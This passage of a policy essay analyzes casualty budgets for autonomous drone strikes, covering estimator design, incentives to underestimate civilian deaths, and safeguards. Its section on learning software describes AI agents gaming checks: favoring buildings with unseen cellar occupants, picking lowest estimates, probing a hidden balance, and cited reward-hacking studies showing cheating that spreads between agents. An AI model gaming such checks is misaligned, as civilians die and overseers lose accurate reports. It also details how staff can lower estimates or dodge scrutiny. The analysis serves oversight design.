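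The charge against a privacy budget does not need to be checked afterwards, because the software generates the noise itself and the designer knows its exact distribution. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard way to examine claims of differential privacy. Nobody can prove a similar limit on the casualties from a strike, because the attacker does not control how many people are in the building. Charging for everyone who could normally live there would rule out most strikes in a city, and the charge could still be too low, as it would have been for the Malaka family's house in Gaza.

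| | Launch limit | Privacy budget | Casualty budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount compared with the limit | Expected casualties | Upper bound on privacy loss | Casualty estimate |
| Adds up over many actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Support for the number | Models checked against tests and past flights | Mathematical proof | Tables with no public check against real deaths |
| Review afterward | Before the vehicle's next flight | None needed if the software works as designed | Often none |

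A casualty budget therefore adds up charges as a privacy budget does, but without a proof that the sum is reliable. It could more realistically be supported by empirical evidence, as launch limits are. Armed forces carry out far more strikes than rocket companies carry out launches, so by investigating a fair sample of strikes they could collect more evidence in one campaign than the launch industry has in decades.

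### Better estimates of who is there

Researchers have recently made progress on one part of the problem, giving a reliable range for the number of people in a small area. *Puffin* (Jobanputra, Vollmer and Großmann, 2026) uses satellite data to divide a district's census total among small cells. The most common population maps give a single number for each cell, but *Puffin* also gives an interval that should contain the true number 90 percent of the time. A charging rule could use the upper end of such an interval.

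The first intervals were too narrow, so Jobanputra and colleagues corrected them in two steps. The second step required detailed census counts from some of the regions. They tested the method on German and US data, which include such counts. The corrected intervals contained the true number about as often as they should.

That result is an average over all the cells, so the intervals could be right for thousands of ordinary streets and wrong for the few places where people have crowded together, which matter most to a casualty budget. The estimates are also weakest at the smallest scale. Around Berlin, they explained 68 percent of the variation when Puffin divided 10-kilometer squares into 5-kilometer cells, but only 12 percent when it divided 200-meter squares into 100-meter cells. A census also records where people live, which may differ from where they are at two in the afternoon.

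War would make the intervals less reliable, because they depend on conditions staying similar to those in which researchers calibrated them. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that standard intervals can miss the true value too often when conditions change. A known correction gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, but it requires an estimate of how the conditions differ. In *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, Choi (2026) tried to adapt intervals for air pollution to new conditions. The intervals still contained the true value much less often than intended when Choi moved them from spring to autumn or from one year to the next. Conditions in a city under bombardment change much more than air pollution does between seasons.

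*Beyond Point Predictions* (2026), another satellite project with the same limitation, maps wealth across a continent with an interval for each place. It treats the intervals on the finished map as descriptive, because the places surveyed for calibration differ from the places on the map. Nobody appears to have published calibrated intervals for the number of people inside a particular building during a war. An army could count residents house by house in a district it already held and calibrate its intervals there, but families may crowd together differently in the districts it is still bombing.

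## Who computes the charge

A checker can't use even a well-calibrated interval until somebody looks up the building, applies the charging rule and sends a number. In the US military, that work involves several organizations. The designer of a token system would have to decide whose number the checker accepts, and what the checker does when there is no time to ask for one.

### Who produces the estimate now

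The 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff requires a trained analyst to fill in the worksheet. The military's Joint Targeting School teaches the method and keeps a master file of exam questions. The services and regional commands can run their own courses if the school accredits them, and can add to the school's material but not remove any. Commands must make sure that their analysts are certified and know the rules of engagement for the theater. A registry on a classified network records each analyst's training and certification.

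Much of the data the analyst enters comes from other organizations. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, an inter-service body, produces the tables of damage radii. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research center, produces the population density tables, and the commands tell the laboratory which tables they need most. A war in a country that no command had made a priority could therefore begin with poor population tables. For some targets, the analyst also needs help from specialists. For example, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency predicts where a toxic cloud would drift, and the Naval Oceanographic Office estimates the casualties if a dam breaks.

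For years the standard program was DCiDE. Its successor, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE), lets one user locate the target, choose the weapon and estimate the damage. The coordinating group validates software that calculates damage radii. It also accredits tools that estimate how well a wall shields a building, because ordinary line-of-sight programs may misrepresent how weapons and fuzes behave. These checks cover the physics of the weapon, but they don't show whether the predicted casualties match the number that investigators later find.

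People disagree about whether anyone can measure that match. The Pentagon has remarked that nobody can practically isolate the effect of any one tool. That is a fair point about whether a tool saves lives, since nobody knows how many people would have died without it. Accuracy is a narrower question, which could be tested by comparing stored estimates with careful counts at the same sites. This would be difficult and expensive, but it wouldn't require knowing what would have happened without the software.

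The military already accepts a less thorough figure from someone closer to the target when the full process would take too long. This figure is the field estimate, the "degraded mode" for observers and aircrews. The choice between the full process and a quicker estimate would arise far more often in an autonomous mission.

### What a signed estimate proves

A valid signature on an estimate, like one on a token, proves only that someone with the estimator's key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. If the analyst mistyped 60 as 6, or an intruder altered the density table before the calculation, the wrong number will still have a valid signature.

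If the estimator signs the inputs along with the total, the checker can repeat the calculation. In the earlier command post example, the estimate for a daytime strike rose from 6 to 15 when the aimpoint moved one foot closer to the apartment block. If the signed worksheet gave the closer aimpoint but a total of 6, the checker would find the discrepancy and refuse the strike.

A checker could also enforce some of the instruction's own rules. The registry of analysts could supply a list of acceptable signing keys, so that an estimate from someone without certification would fail. The imagery behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, although the joint force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the area. The checker could compare the image's date with the limit and look for a signed extension.

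All of these tests check the paperwork. An image taken 89 days ago would pass even if a family had moved into the building the day after it was taken. The checker can confirm that the worksheet lists 12 residents for a building, but it cannot count the people who live there.

A signed statement of how sure the staff are that they have the right target would be especially valuable, because many civilian deaths follow from misidentification, but it would need a common scale. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had not standardized the confidence levels that intelligence must reach before a commander can claim positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the action plan had asked only for common terminology. Without standard levels, one headquarters might use "reasonable certainty" to mean 80 percent and another to mean 95 percent, and both statements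 would carry valid signatures.

Signatures would be most useful after a strike. If the estimate was 0 and 40 people died, investigators could see which office had produced the estimate and which photograph and table it had used. Nobody could quietly replace the worksheet, as long as the ledger kept its own copy.

### Four possible estimators

The weapon could compute its own charge, or the planning staff could do it, as it does now. The issuer could instead give the job to a separate cell or server, or require two independent estimates and charge the higher one.

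| Estimator | Data needed | Speed | Radio link | Conflict of interest | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone | Radii, density tables and building maps on board, plus its own sensors | Under a second for the formula | None | The software that selects strikes also calculates their cost | It takes a civilian building for a military one and counts no civilians |
| Planning staff | Imagery, intelligence reports and the full tables | Minutes to hours | Only for targets found after launch | The staff answer for the mission's success | The estimate is out of date when the weapon is released |
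| Separate cell or server | The same, preferably with sources of its own | Minutes to hours for people, seconds for a server | For every target found after launch | Weaker, if the mission commander does not control its staff | A backlog, or a view limited to what the planners send |
| Two estimators | Two sets of data from different sources | That of the slower one | If either is remote | Both must estimate too low to reduce the charge | Both rely on the same wrong source |

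A drone that computes its own charge can keep working under jamming, and it has the latest view of the target. If a line of people walks into the house next door, the drone can raise its estimate at once, while a planner's worksheet would still show the usual density. But its cameras can't see people in a cellar. The drone would also have to carry tables that the military keeps on a classified network, and an enemy who recovered the wreck might recover the tables too.

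The more serious weakness is that one mistake can corrupt both the approval of the target and the charge. If the drone's software misidentifies a school as a barracks, it will approve the target and count the people inside as soldiers, for a charge of zero. The software may also compare thousands of combinations of weapon, aimpoint and time. If it searches for a low charge, it will tend to select combinations whose charge is underestimated, even if it wasn't designed to cheat. An example is an aimpoint one foot on the favorable side of a line.

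Planning staff can draw on intercepted calls, informants and days of video, which a drone usually lacks. They can also sign estimates for fixed targets before launch, so the drone doesn't need a communications link to get them, but those estimates can become outdated during the flight. Targets that turn up later need a new estimate, which a drone that has lost contact can't get. The staff may also have a conflict of interest, because the same people may have proposed the target and picked the weapon. They have professional reasons to be honest, but nobody outside the team has to agree with their estimate.

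These two arrangements would work better together. The staff could sign an estimate before launch, and the drone could be allowed to raise it but never lower it. A sensor error could then make the mission too cautious, but it could not reduce the charge for an attack below the staff's estimate.

### A separate cell and a second opinion

A separate cell would need fewer people than one might expect from the pace of a modern air campaign. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour per target and works a 12-hour shift (both figures are invented). The 355 strikes a day that US forces averaged in Iran would take about 178 hours of work, or 15 analysts. The 1,000 targets of the first day would take 42 analysts, but staff could have assessed most of those before the war. The roughly 100 dynamic targets a day would need about five analysts, although these targets arrive in bursts and some disappear within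 minutes.

The cell also needs its own access to information. If it sees only the folder that the planners assembled, it can catch a mistake in the arithmetic, but it will probably accept an outdated description of the building. A server that only recalculates the formula could answer within seconds and still repeat every error in the planners' inputs.

The issuer, or a headquarters above the issuer, would be a better employer for the cell's staff than the mission commander. If the staff depend on the commander for their next promotion, they have little independence even when the cell is formally separate. An experiment with pollution auditors in India found that who chooses and pays an inspector can change what the inspector reports.

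The benefit of a second estimator depends almost entirely on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that displaced families are hiding in a building and that each estimator would miss them one time in five. If the misses are independent, both estimators miss the families in 4 percent of cases ($0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$). But if three-quarters of each estimator's misses come from the same old photograph, both miss the families at least 15 percent of the time, and the second estimator adds very little. Two copies of the same AI model, or two analysts reading the same density table, would have this problem.

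Taking the higher figure also makes the budget run out sooner. Suppose that strikes cause 6 casualties on average and that each estimator independently gives 4 or 8 with equal probability. Each is right on average, but the higher of the two figures is 8 in three cases out of four, so the average charge is 7. A budget of 200 would then cover about 28 strikes instead of 33. If estimates generally run too low, as the evidence from Iraq and Gaza suggests they can, an issuer might welcome this upward bias, but it does not replace measuring how low the estimates run.

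An attacker who takes over one of the two estimators can't make the checker accept a low charge, but can stop the mission by reporting 1,000 casualties for every target. Adding a third estimator and charging the middle figure would prevent this, but would also discard a correct warning from a single estimator. If two estimators had counted only snipers in the house in Mosul and the third had also counted the families, the middle figure would have been zero. It would be safer to charge the highest figure and, when the estimates are far apart, hold the strike for a person to decide, or refuse it if the drone is out of contact.

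The checker can verify that two estimates were signed with different keys, but it can't detect whether one office copied the other's estimate. Each office could encrypt its estimate so that only the checker can read it. This would prevent casual copying over the network, but officers could still share their estimates by phone.

### The independent reviewers the Pentagon had

The closest the US military has come to a separate cell is the staff of its civilian harm program, which grew out of the 2022 action plan. Officials told ProPublica that the staff sometimes served as a "red team" that argued against strikes. According to Bowman's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026), they also watched who entered and left a building, to tell a military headquarters from a school, and considered whether a smaller bomb would be enough.

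Central Command put this plan into practice during Operation Poseidon Archer, a series of strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. It placed red-team analysts and specialists on the civilian environment in its targeting process, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). None of these accounts describes a power to block a strike or a duty to produce a second casualty estimate. They also don't show how often a reviewer changed a commander's mind, so the program's effect on deaths is hard to judge.

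ProPublica reports that the program shrank in 2025 from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command's team was left with one person. Admiral Cooper said the team originally had ten people, but ProPublica puts the number at 16 and says that the command wanted at least nine. By the arithmetic above, a team of 16 doing nothing else could just about have reviewed the strikes from an average day of the Iran campaign, while one person could have reviewed 24 strikes.

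The program declined without a formal decision to end it. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each sent Hegseth proposals for deep cuts, and that May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The inspector general found that Hegseth had announced no decision as of April 2026, but staff had already left. One command official did not want to spend resources on a program that might soon change, and the Army stopped paying for red-team instructors. An independent estimator in a token system could fail in the same way. The token would still name the estimator, and the checker would still require its signature, but nobody would be there to make the estimates. The issuer would then be under pressure to name an easier source.

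The center's remaining staff can't investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike, officials told The Intercept. Wes Bryant, who ran its civilian harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out, said the center survives mainly so that officials can claim to follow the law. He has a grievance, but current officials also criticized the cuts.

A full team could plausibly have prevented the Minab strike, but this is unproven, and the investigation's findings are not public. The team's job was to tell a school from a military building, and if outdated intelligence was the cause, a few hours of recent video might have shown children arriving. The strike came on the first day of the war, so there may have been time to check the target beforehand. But the reviewers would have had to pick that building out of a list of more than a thousand.

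### The AI assistant

The Department of War calls the AI assistant that the center built while losing staff a prototype. Its developers loaded the center's knowledge base into AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, and tested a version connected to Maven during Scarlet Dragon, an 18th Airborne Corps exercise. The 97 percent time saving came from that exercise and applied to one task, validating information about the civilian environment, which civil affairs staff do. At that rate, five hours of work would take nine minutes. Three other Army corps asked for access.

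In a token system, the assistant would supply data to the estimator, since the department does not describe it as producing casualty estimates or judging what happened after a strike. That data could help a great deal, because stale information about who is in a building causes some of the worst errors. But the department, too, gives no figure for the assistant's accuracy.

The center also developed a map layer for Maven that shows the civilian environment to targeting officers, planners and intelligence staff. Showing civilians alongside targets is surely better than leaving them off. But if the planners and a supposedly independent cell both use that layer, a shelter missing from it will be missing from both estimates. Current AI models could read reports, recent images and local news for every target and produce a second estimate within minutes. To be useful, that estimate should come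 from a different model and, more importantly, different data.

### The Pentagon's position

The Pentagon maintains that it complies with the law, and the Joint Staff has said the same. In a December 2025 memo to the inspector general, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote that the department had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that naming an official is not enough, because the law also requires that official to oversee a working policy with uniform procedures for recording and investigating harm.

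The Army's acting secretary also called the program redundant, according to ProPublica, and Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats restrict the people who fight. Targeting staff already estimate civilian casualties, so a second group repeats some of their work, but the purpose of repeating it is to catch errors. The objection would be convincing only if the reviewers rarely found anything the planners had missed. The commanders who used the reviewers evidently thought they found more than that, since Central Command told Hegseth's staff that the program had improved its "precision and accuracy".

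Colby's April 2026 proposal would restart the program with 70 people, let every regional command rebuild a team, and move the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. In his memo, he justified the number by the need to investigate harm, report to Congress and compensate people for their losses, all of which happen after a strike. The new teams might also review targets beforehand, but a casualty budget would require them to do so for every charge.

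Hegseth had not approved the proposal when Bowman reported on it on August 31, and no decision appears to have become public since. In September, Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that no American delegation would attend a meeting on the subject at NATO headquarters, although the United States had co-founded the effort. If a US commander issued a token with a casualty budget today, the estimates would most likely come from the planning staff whose strikes the budget is meant to limit.

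## Incentives to underestimate when the budget runs low

Staff who estimate casualties for their own strikes always have some reason to keep the numbers low, and a casualty budget strengthens that reason as the balance falls. A low estimate early in a mission saves a little budget that the mission may never need, but near the end the same estimate can determine whether the next strike happens.

A rough calculation shows how much the temptation grows. Suppose the honest estimate for a strike is $e$ and the staff report a lower number, $r$. Let $p$ be the chance that the mission will run out of budget before it runs out of targets, and $v$ the value of one more unit of budget if that happens. As long as the strike would pass either way, the gain from the lower report is about

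$$p \times v \times (e - r).$$

Suppose each strike is worth 100 points to the mission and has an honest estimate of 12 civilian casualties. Once budget is scarce, each unit of it is worth about 8 points. Reporting 8 instead of 12 saves 4 units. On the first day, with a balance of 200 and a 10 percent chance of ever running out, the staff gain about 3 points by doing this. Three weeks later, when a shortage is almost certain, they gain about 33. When the balance reaches 8, the checker refuses the strike at 12 and permits it at 8, so the lower report is worth as much as 100 points if no smaller strike could have used what was left. If the staff rate the risk of getting caught at 20 points throughout, they have no reason to cheat on the first day and a strong reason at the end.

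The cap of 20 per strike creates a similar temptation to underestimate, however much of the budget remains, but only for strikes with honest estimates a little above 20. The old American cutoff value gave less reason to underestimate, if superiors really did grant every request to exceed it.

A low balance favors underestimates even when everyone is honest. Suppose each strike threatens 6 people, and the estimates are rough but unbiased, coming out at 2, 6 or 10 equally often. With a full budget, all the strikes pass and the average charge is 6, so the errors cancel out. With a balance of 3, only the strikes estimated at 2 can pass, so every permitted strike is underestimated by 4 people.

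Nobody appears to have measured the pressure to underestimate in casualty estimates, but economists have measured it in banks. Regulators let many banks estimate their own risks, and a higher estimate means that the bank needs more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A bank short of capital therefore has a reason to underestimate its risk, much like a mission short of casualty budget. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' reported trading risk with their later losses. After a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported risk levels substantially more often in the next quarter. This effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress.

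To separate incentives from poor forecasting, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates for loans they had made jointly to the same borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower estimates, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, found differences of up to one percentage point in the estimated chance of default, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as 33 percent. Unlike targeting staff, banks have money at stake, so we can infer little about war from the size of the effect. The pattern across loans is more likely to apply to targeting, which suggests that the worst underestimates would be for crowded buildings that nobody has watched closely.

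### Where judgment enters the estimate

An analyst can lower an estimate without falsifying a worksheet, because the US method leaves several choices to judgment. The analyst may use the standard population density for a building or replace it with better information, if there is any. Someone also has to judge whether a wall would protect the people behind it and whether those people are civilians. For large sites that serve both soldiers and civilians, the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff added a procedure for working out what percentage of the site a weapon would affect.

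The strike on the command post, with its night estimate of 12, shows how far such choices can move the total. Six of the 12 casualties were in the apartment block and six in the house. Each row below changes one judgment and leaves the rest alone:

| Judgment | Change | Night estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original worksheet | 12 |
| Share of the block inside the circle | 20 percent instead of 25 | 11 |
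| Civilian status | Three of the six people in the house are fighters | 9 |
| Occupancy | A third of all residents have left | 8 |
| Shielding | A wall protects everyone in the house | 6 |

Together, the smaller share of the block, the departed residents and the wall bring the estimate down to 4. An analyst could defend each change with a plausible report or photograph, and all three may be correct. The danger is that staff with a balance of 5 would look hard for a wall, which they would not bother to do with a balance of 200, and would not look for a displaced family that might have moved in.

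The judgment of who is a civilian can change the estimate most, because it can remove everyone in a building from the count. In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed what they took to be three ISIS staging areas outside Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported 85 fighters killed. They had hit houses, according to Azmat Khan's New York Times investigation, which appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. This looks like an error, not a response to a numerical limit. But a budget would give staff a new reason to accept such an error, because people they class as fighters would not count against it.

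### Self-defense strikes in Syria

Staff can also leave the estimate alone and move the strike into a category that gets less scrutiny. In December 2021 the New York Times reported that a secret American strike cell in Syria, Talon Anvil, had done this repeatedly. Stars and Stripes (2021) summarized the investigation, which relied on four officials who had dealt directly with the unit on hundreds of strikes. The cell operated from 2014 to 2019, sometimes with fewer than 20 people, and a Delta Force noncommissioned officer often led the shift.

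A planned strike had to go through measures meant to protect civilians, while a strike in self-defense could follow a shorter process. The officials said that Talon Anvil improperly claimed self-defense on many missions, even when the target was far from any fighting. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who co-wrote the RAND study, told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly every year the cell operated. He put the rate at ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan.

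Several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread pattern of carelessness, and General Townsend blamed the deaths on "the misfortunes of war". Wes Bryant, who had directed air strikes and would later run harm assessments at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, wrote a longer rebuttal, *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022), published by the Lieber Institute. He explained that the American rules allow self-defense against imminent threats to partner forces as well as to US troops, and set no fixed distance limit. Enemy artillery, for example, can threaten soldiers from miles away. He also cited a 2018 Pentagon review that found that letting lower-ranking commanders approve strikes had not directly increased civilian casualties.

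Bryant is right that distance alone proves little. The comparison with Afghanistan is weak evidence too, because the fighting in Syria differed in many ways. But he and the anonymous officials agree that self-defense strikes go through a faster process, and he says the category exists for that reason. They disagree about whether the cell abused the category, and outsiders can't settle that without the strike records.

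Any such category would become more attractive as a casualty budget ran low. The American rules preserve a commander's inherent right of self-defense, so an issuer would probably have to let some strikes go ahead however little of the budget remained. If those strikes also didn't count against the budget, staff would have two reasons to claim self-defense, because the strike would go ahead and the budget would stay intact. The ledger should therefore count them like any other strikes. Staff could also get around the limit by using the guns and small rockets that the US method exempts from casualty estimates.

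Two of the Times's sources said that members of Talon Anvil regularly turned drone cameras away at key moments so that a later investigation would have no video. If so, the people whose strikes most needed checking could prevent some of the evidence from being recorded.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on biased estimates comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested another arrangement on 473 plants.

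Under the existing system, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a false report could end an auditor's career. Even so, when independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places, they found that 29 percent of audits had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, many of them just below it. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

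For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to the plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

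False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. Many firms worked under both systems at once, and the result held when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under each, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest auditors. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones improved most. Because all four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which mattered most, though other evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

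Some of this should carry over to casualty estimates. Military analysts also have certificates and rules, and the experiment shows that false reporting can be widespread despite both. Under a casualty budget, a cluster of estimates just below the remaining balance would be a warning sign, like the readings just below the legal limit. If planners found it harder to avoid honest estimates, they might respond as the plants did and look for less harmful ways to hit their targets.

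The differences are large, however. An engineer can measure a factory's waste water again ten days later, while a strike may destroy the building, kill the people inside and leave nobody able to enter the area. Auditors reported measurements, but a casualty estimate is a forecast and can be badly wrong even when it is honest. A bonus might not influence military staff much, because they want the mission to succeed and may be trying to protect other soldiers. The Gujarat regulator wanted the truth, whereas an issuer who wants more strikes may be content with low estimates. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

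### Using up the budget before it lapses

When a mission reaches its last days with much of its casualty budget unused, staff have no reason to underestimate casualties, but they may approve strikes that they would have turned down earlier. This pressure underlies Schmitt's warning that officers could read a limit as a quota.

Most government departments face a similar deadline because they lose any money they have not committed by the end of the fiscal year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the year as in an average week before it. The paper's 2013 version drew on 14.6 million purchases between 2004 and 2009. It also found that, among 686 large computing projects, those begun in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower quality rating.

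Even a careful agency may buy things of little value at the end of its budget year. It can't predict its needs, so it sensibly keeps a reserve early in the year. If no emergency comes, it spends the reserve before the deadline, because the money is worth nothing to it afterward. A commander with a 30-day token would likewise have good reason to hold back budget for a missile launcher that might appear on day 29. If it never appeared, 60 casualties might remain in the budget on the last evening for strikes on targets like the parked truck.

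The Department of Justice can carry unspent computing money into the next year, and its computing purchases showed neither the year-end rush nor the drop in quality. Liebman and Mahoney note that the evidence on quality comes from one agency and a small number of contracts. In their model, even a three-month extension achieved almost three-quarters of the possible gain. An issuer could likewise let an unused balance carry over into the next token, but then two quiet months could leave a third mission with a budget of 600 civilian casualties.

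Unlike unspent money, which an agency could have used, an unused casualty budget means that fewer civilians were at risk. The issuer can say so in the orders and avoid basing the next budget on how much the last mission used. Otherwise commanders would learn, as some agencies reportedly have, that leaving part of a budget unused leads to a smaller one next time. Requiring a minimum military value for every strike would also help, although somebody would have to assign the values.

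### Software that learns what the estimator misses

Training could produce the same bias in software. Suppose developers train mission software in a simulator and reward it for every target it destroys with the checker's permission. Training strengthens whatever choices led to a reward. If the estimator can't detect people in cellars, a strike that threatens ten people in a cellar is charged as 0, while one that threatens ten people upstairs is charged as 10. The software can therefore destroy more targets within its budget by favoring buildings where people are in the cellar rather than upstairs. It could do this without any concept of a cellar, by learning to prefer some visible feature that those buildings share.

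Even without training, software that compares many options would drift toward underestimates. Suppose each strike would cause 6 casualties, and the software's estimate is equally likely to be 2, 6 or 10. These estimates are rough but unbiased, so with one option per target, a budget of 200 covers about 33 strikes and about 200 real casualties. With ten options per target and independent errors, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one option has an estimate of 2. If the software always picked the lowest estimate, it could make nearly 100 strikes and cause almost 600 casualties while the ledger showed only 200.

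Current AI agents exploit the checks on their work, some far more than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent.

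None of these tests involved weapons, and the low rates show that developers can greatly reduce the problem. But even a low rate matters when software acts often. If the 0.8 percent rate somehow carried over to a campaign of 355 strikes a day, about three strikes a day would pass the check by exploiting it. The software would also have been trained differently from these general-purpose models, under a limit that directly rewards low estimates.

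Cheating can spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Rejection was a poor deterrent, since 34 percent cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

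Drones that learned from a shared record of permitted strikes could pick up one another's accidental discoveries. Even if the checker refused a suspicious strike, the other drones might still learn something from the attempt. It would be safer to prevent the software from learning during a mission and to hide each drone's proposals from the others, though the drones would then adapt to the enemy more slowly.

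Developers could also train the software in a simulator, where the true number of people in every building is known, and penalize it for simulated casualties instead of the estimated casualties deducted from its budget. This should remove the incentive to target buildings with people sheltering in the cellar, as long as the simulator includes those people. If it doesn't, the software would have no reason to avoid them. Developers could then check the software's strikes with a second estimator that was not used in training, and look for strikes that the two estimators score very differently.

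### Five remedies

The most obvious remedy is to move the estimators outside the mission commander's control, but this requires analysts, time and communications links. Outsiders also differ in strictness. *Inconsistent Regulators* studied American banks that state and federal supervisors inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. It found that federal supervisors downgraded the banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did, and that the banks reported more bad loans under federal supervision. An issuer who could choose between two outside offices might therefore choose the more lenient one. Assigning strikes to offices at random, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat, would prevent that but would not make either office stricter.

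An issuer could instead score estimators on accuracy and use the scores in promotions, but the choice of scoring rule matters. In the workshop example, a strike causes 3 casualties in 95 percent of cases and 63 in the other 5 percent, so the expected number is 6. If the score is the average distance between estimate and result, an estimator does better by reporting 3 than 6. Squaring the distance fixes this in theory, because the average penalty is then 171 for a report of 6 and 180 for a report of 3. But a report of 3 still matches the result 95 percent of the time, so it would take hundreds of investigated strikes for the scores to distinguish honest estimators from those who underestimate.

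Poor records would make the scores harmful. When nobody finds the bodies, the recorded result is zero, and the analyst who predicted zero gets the best score. The scores should therefore use only sites that investigators have selected at random and visited, which is expensive and often impossible during the fighting. Analysts would also need to see the findings. McNerney and colleagues found in interviews that even the people involved in an incident often never saw the results of the investigation.

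Later charges for undercounts would give staff a reason to be careful while plenty of budget remained. The penalty is weakest when the budget is nearly gone and staff are most tempted to underestimate, because a mission with a balance of 2 has little left to deduct. The issuer could take the missing amount from the commander's next budget, but someone else may be in command by then. Later charges also give staff a reason not to look for bodies, which would be a serious problem if the military relied on the same units for its post-strike assessments.

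Hiding the balance from the estimator is easy and addresses the cause directly. An analyst who doesn't know whether 8 or 180 remains can't tell when a low estimate will matter. But the balance would be hard to keep secret. A single office that produced every estimate could add them up, and a commander who knew the balance could tell the analyst what number was needed. If mission software could submit proposals with different charges and withdraw them freely, it could use the checker's answers to find any whole-number balance from 0 to 200 with eight proposals. A limit on withdrawn proposals would make this harder, but would also penalize crews that call off a strike because a child has appeared. Hiding the balance also makes it difficult for planners to save budget for important targets.

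Random re-estimation, in which a second team repeats some estimates without seeing the first result, is probably the most effective safeguard for the work it requires. Checking 20 percent of 355 daily strikes would require 71 estimates, which three analysts on 12-hour shifts could produce at half an hour each. If an analyst deliberately lowered ten estimates, there would be an 89 percent chance of at least one being checked, but the chance would fall to 20 percent if the analyst lowered only the last estimate before the budget ran out.

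The checks should therefore become more frequent as the balance falls. One simple rule would set the chance of a check equal to the charge divided by the balance. A strike with a charge of 6 would then have a 3 percent chance of being checked at a balance of 200 and a 75 percent chance at a balance of 8. Over a mission of 33 such strikes, the second team would repeat fewer than four estimates on average.

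The second team can stop a bad strike only if it finishes before the weapon is released, and a fleeting target may be gone by then. The team also needs its own information about the building. Even with good information, two honest analysts could estimate 4 and 12 civilian casualties for the command post, so only a pattern of low estimates when little of the budget remains would show that someone had been deliberately lowering them.

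## What happens when the budget runs out

A mission that keeps finding targets will eventually propose a strike whose charge is larger than the balance. The checker can block the strike, hold it while the issuer considers adding to the budget, or log a warning and allow the strike. None of these ends the mission. A strike with a charge of zero passes even when the balance is zero, so a drone could keep attacking isolated vehicles in the desert, along with any building that the estimator wrongly classed as empty.

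### Refuse, ask or warn

Suppose the budget has 3 civilian casualties left and a patrol comes under machine-gun fire from a house. A strike on the house is estimated to cause 5.

| Response | Patrol under fire | Drone out of contact | Civilians near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Gets no strike from weapons under the token | Keeps to the limit without a radio link | Safe from any strike estimated above the balance |
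| Hold and ask | Waits for an answer | Can't ask, so it needs a default | Safe unless the issuer agrees |
| Warn and proceed | Gets the strike at once | Strikes, and nobody sees the warning in time | No protection from the budget |

A refusal is hardest on the patrol, but it only applies to weapons that the token governs. A piloted aircraft or an artillery battery could still hit the house under the ordinary rules, with a commander judging proportionality. Any casualties from that attack would be missing from the ledger unless the issuer required staff to enter them.

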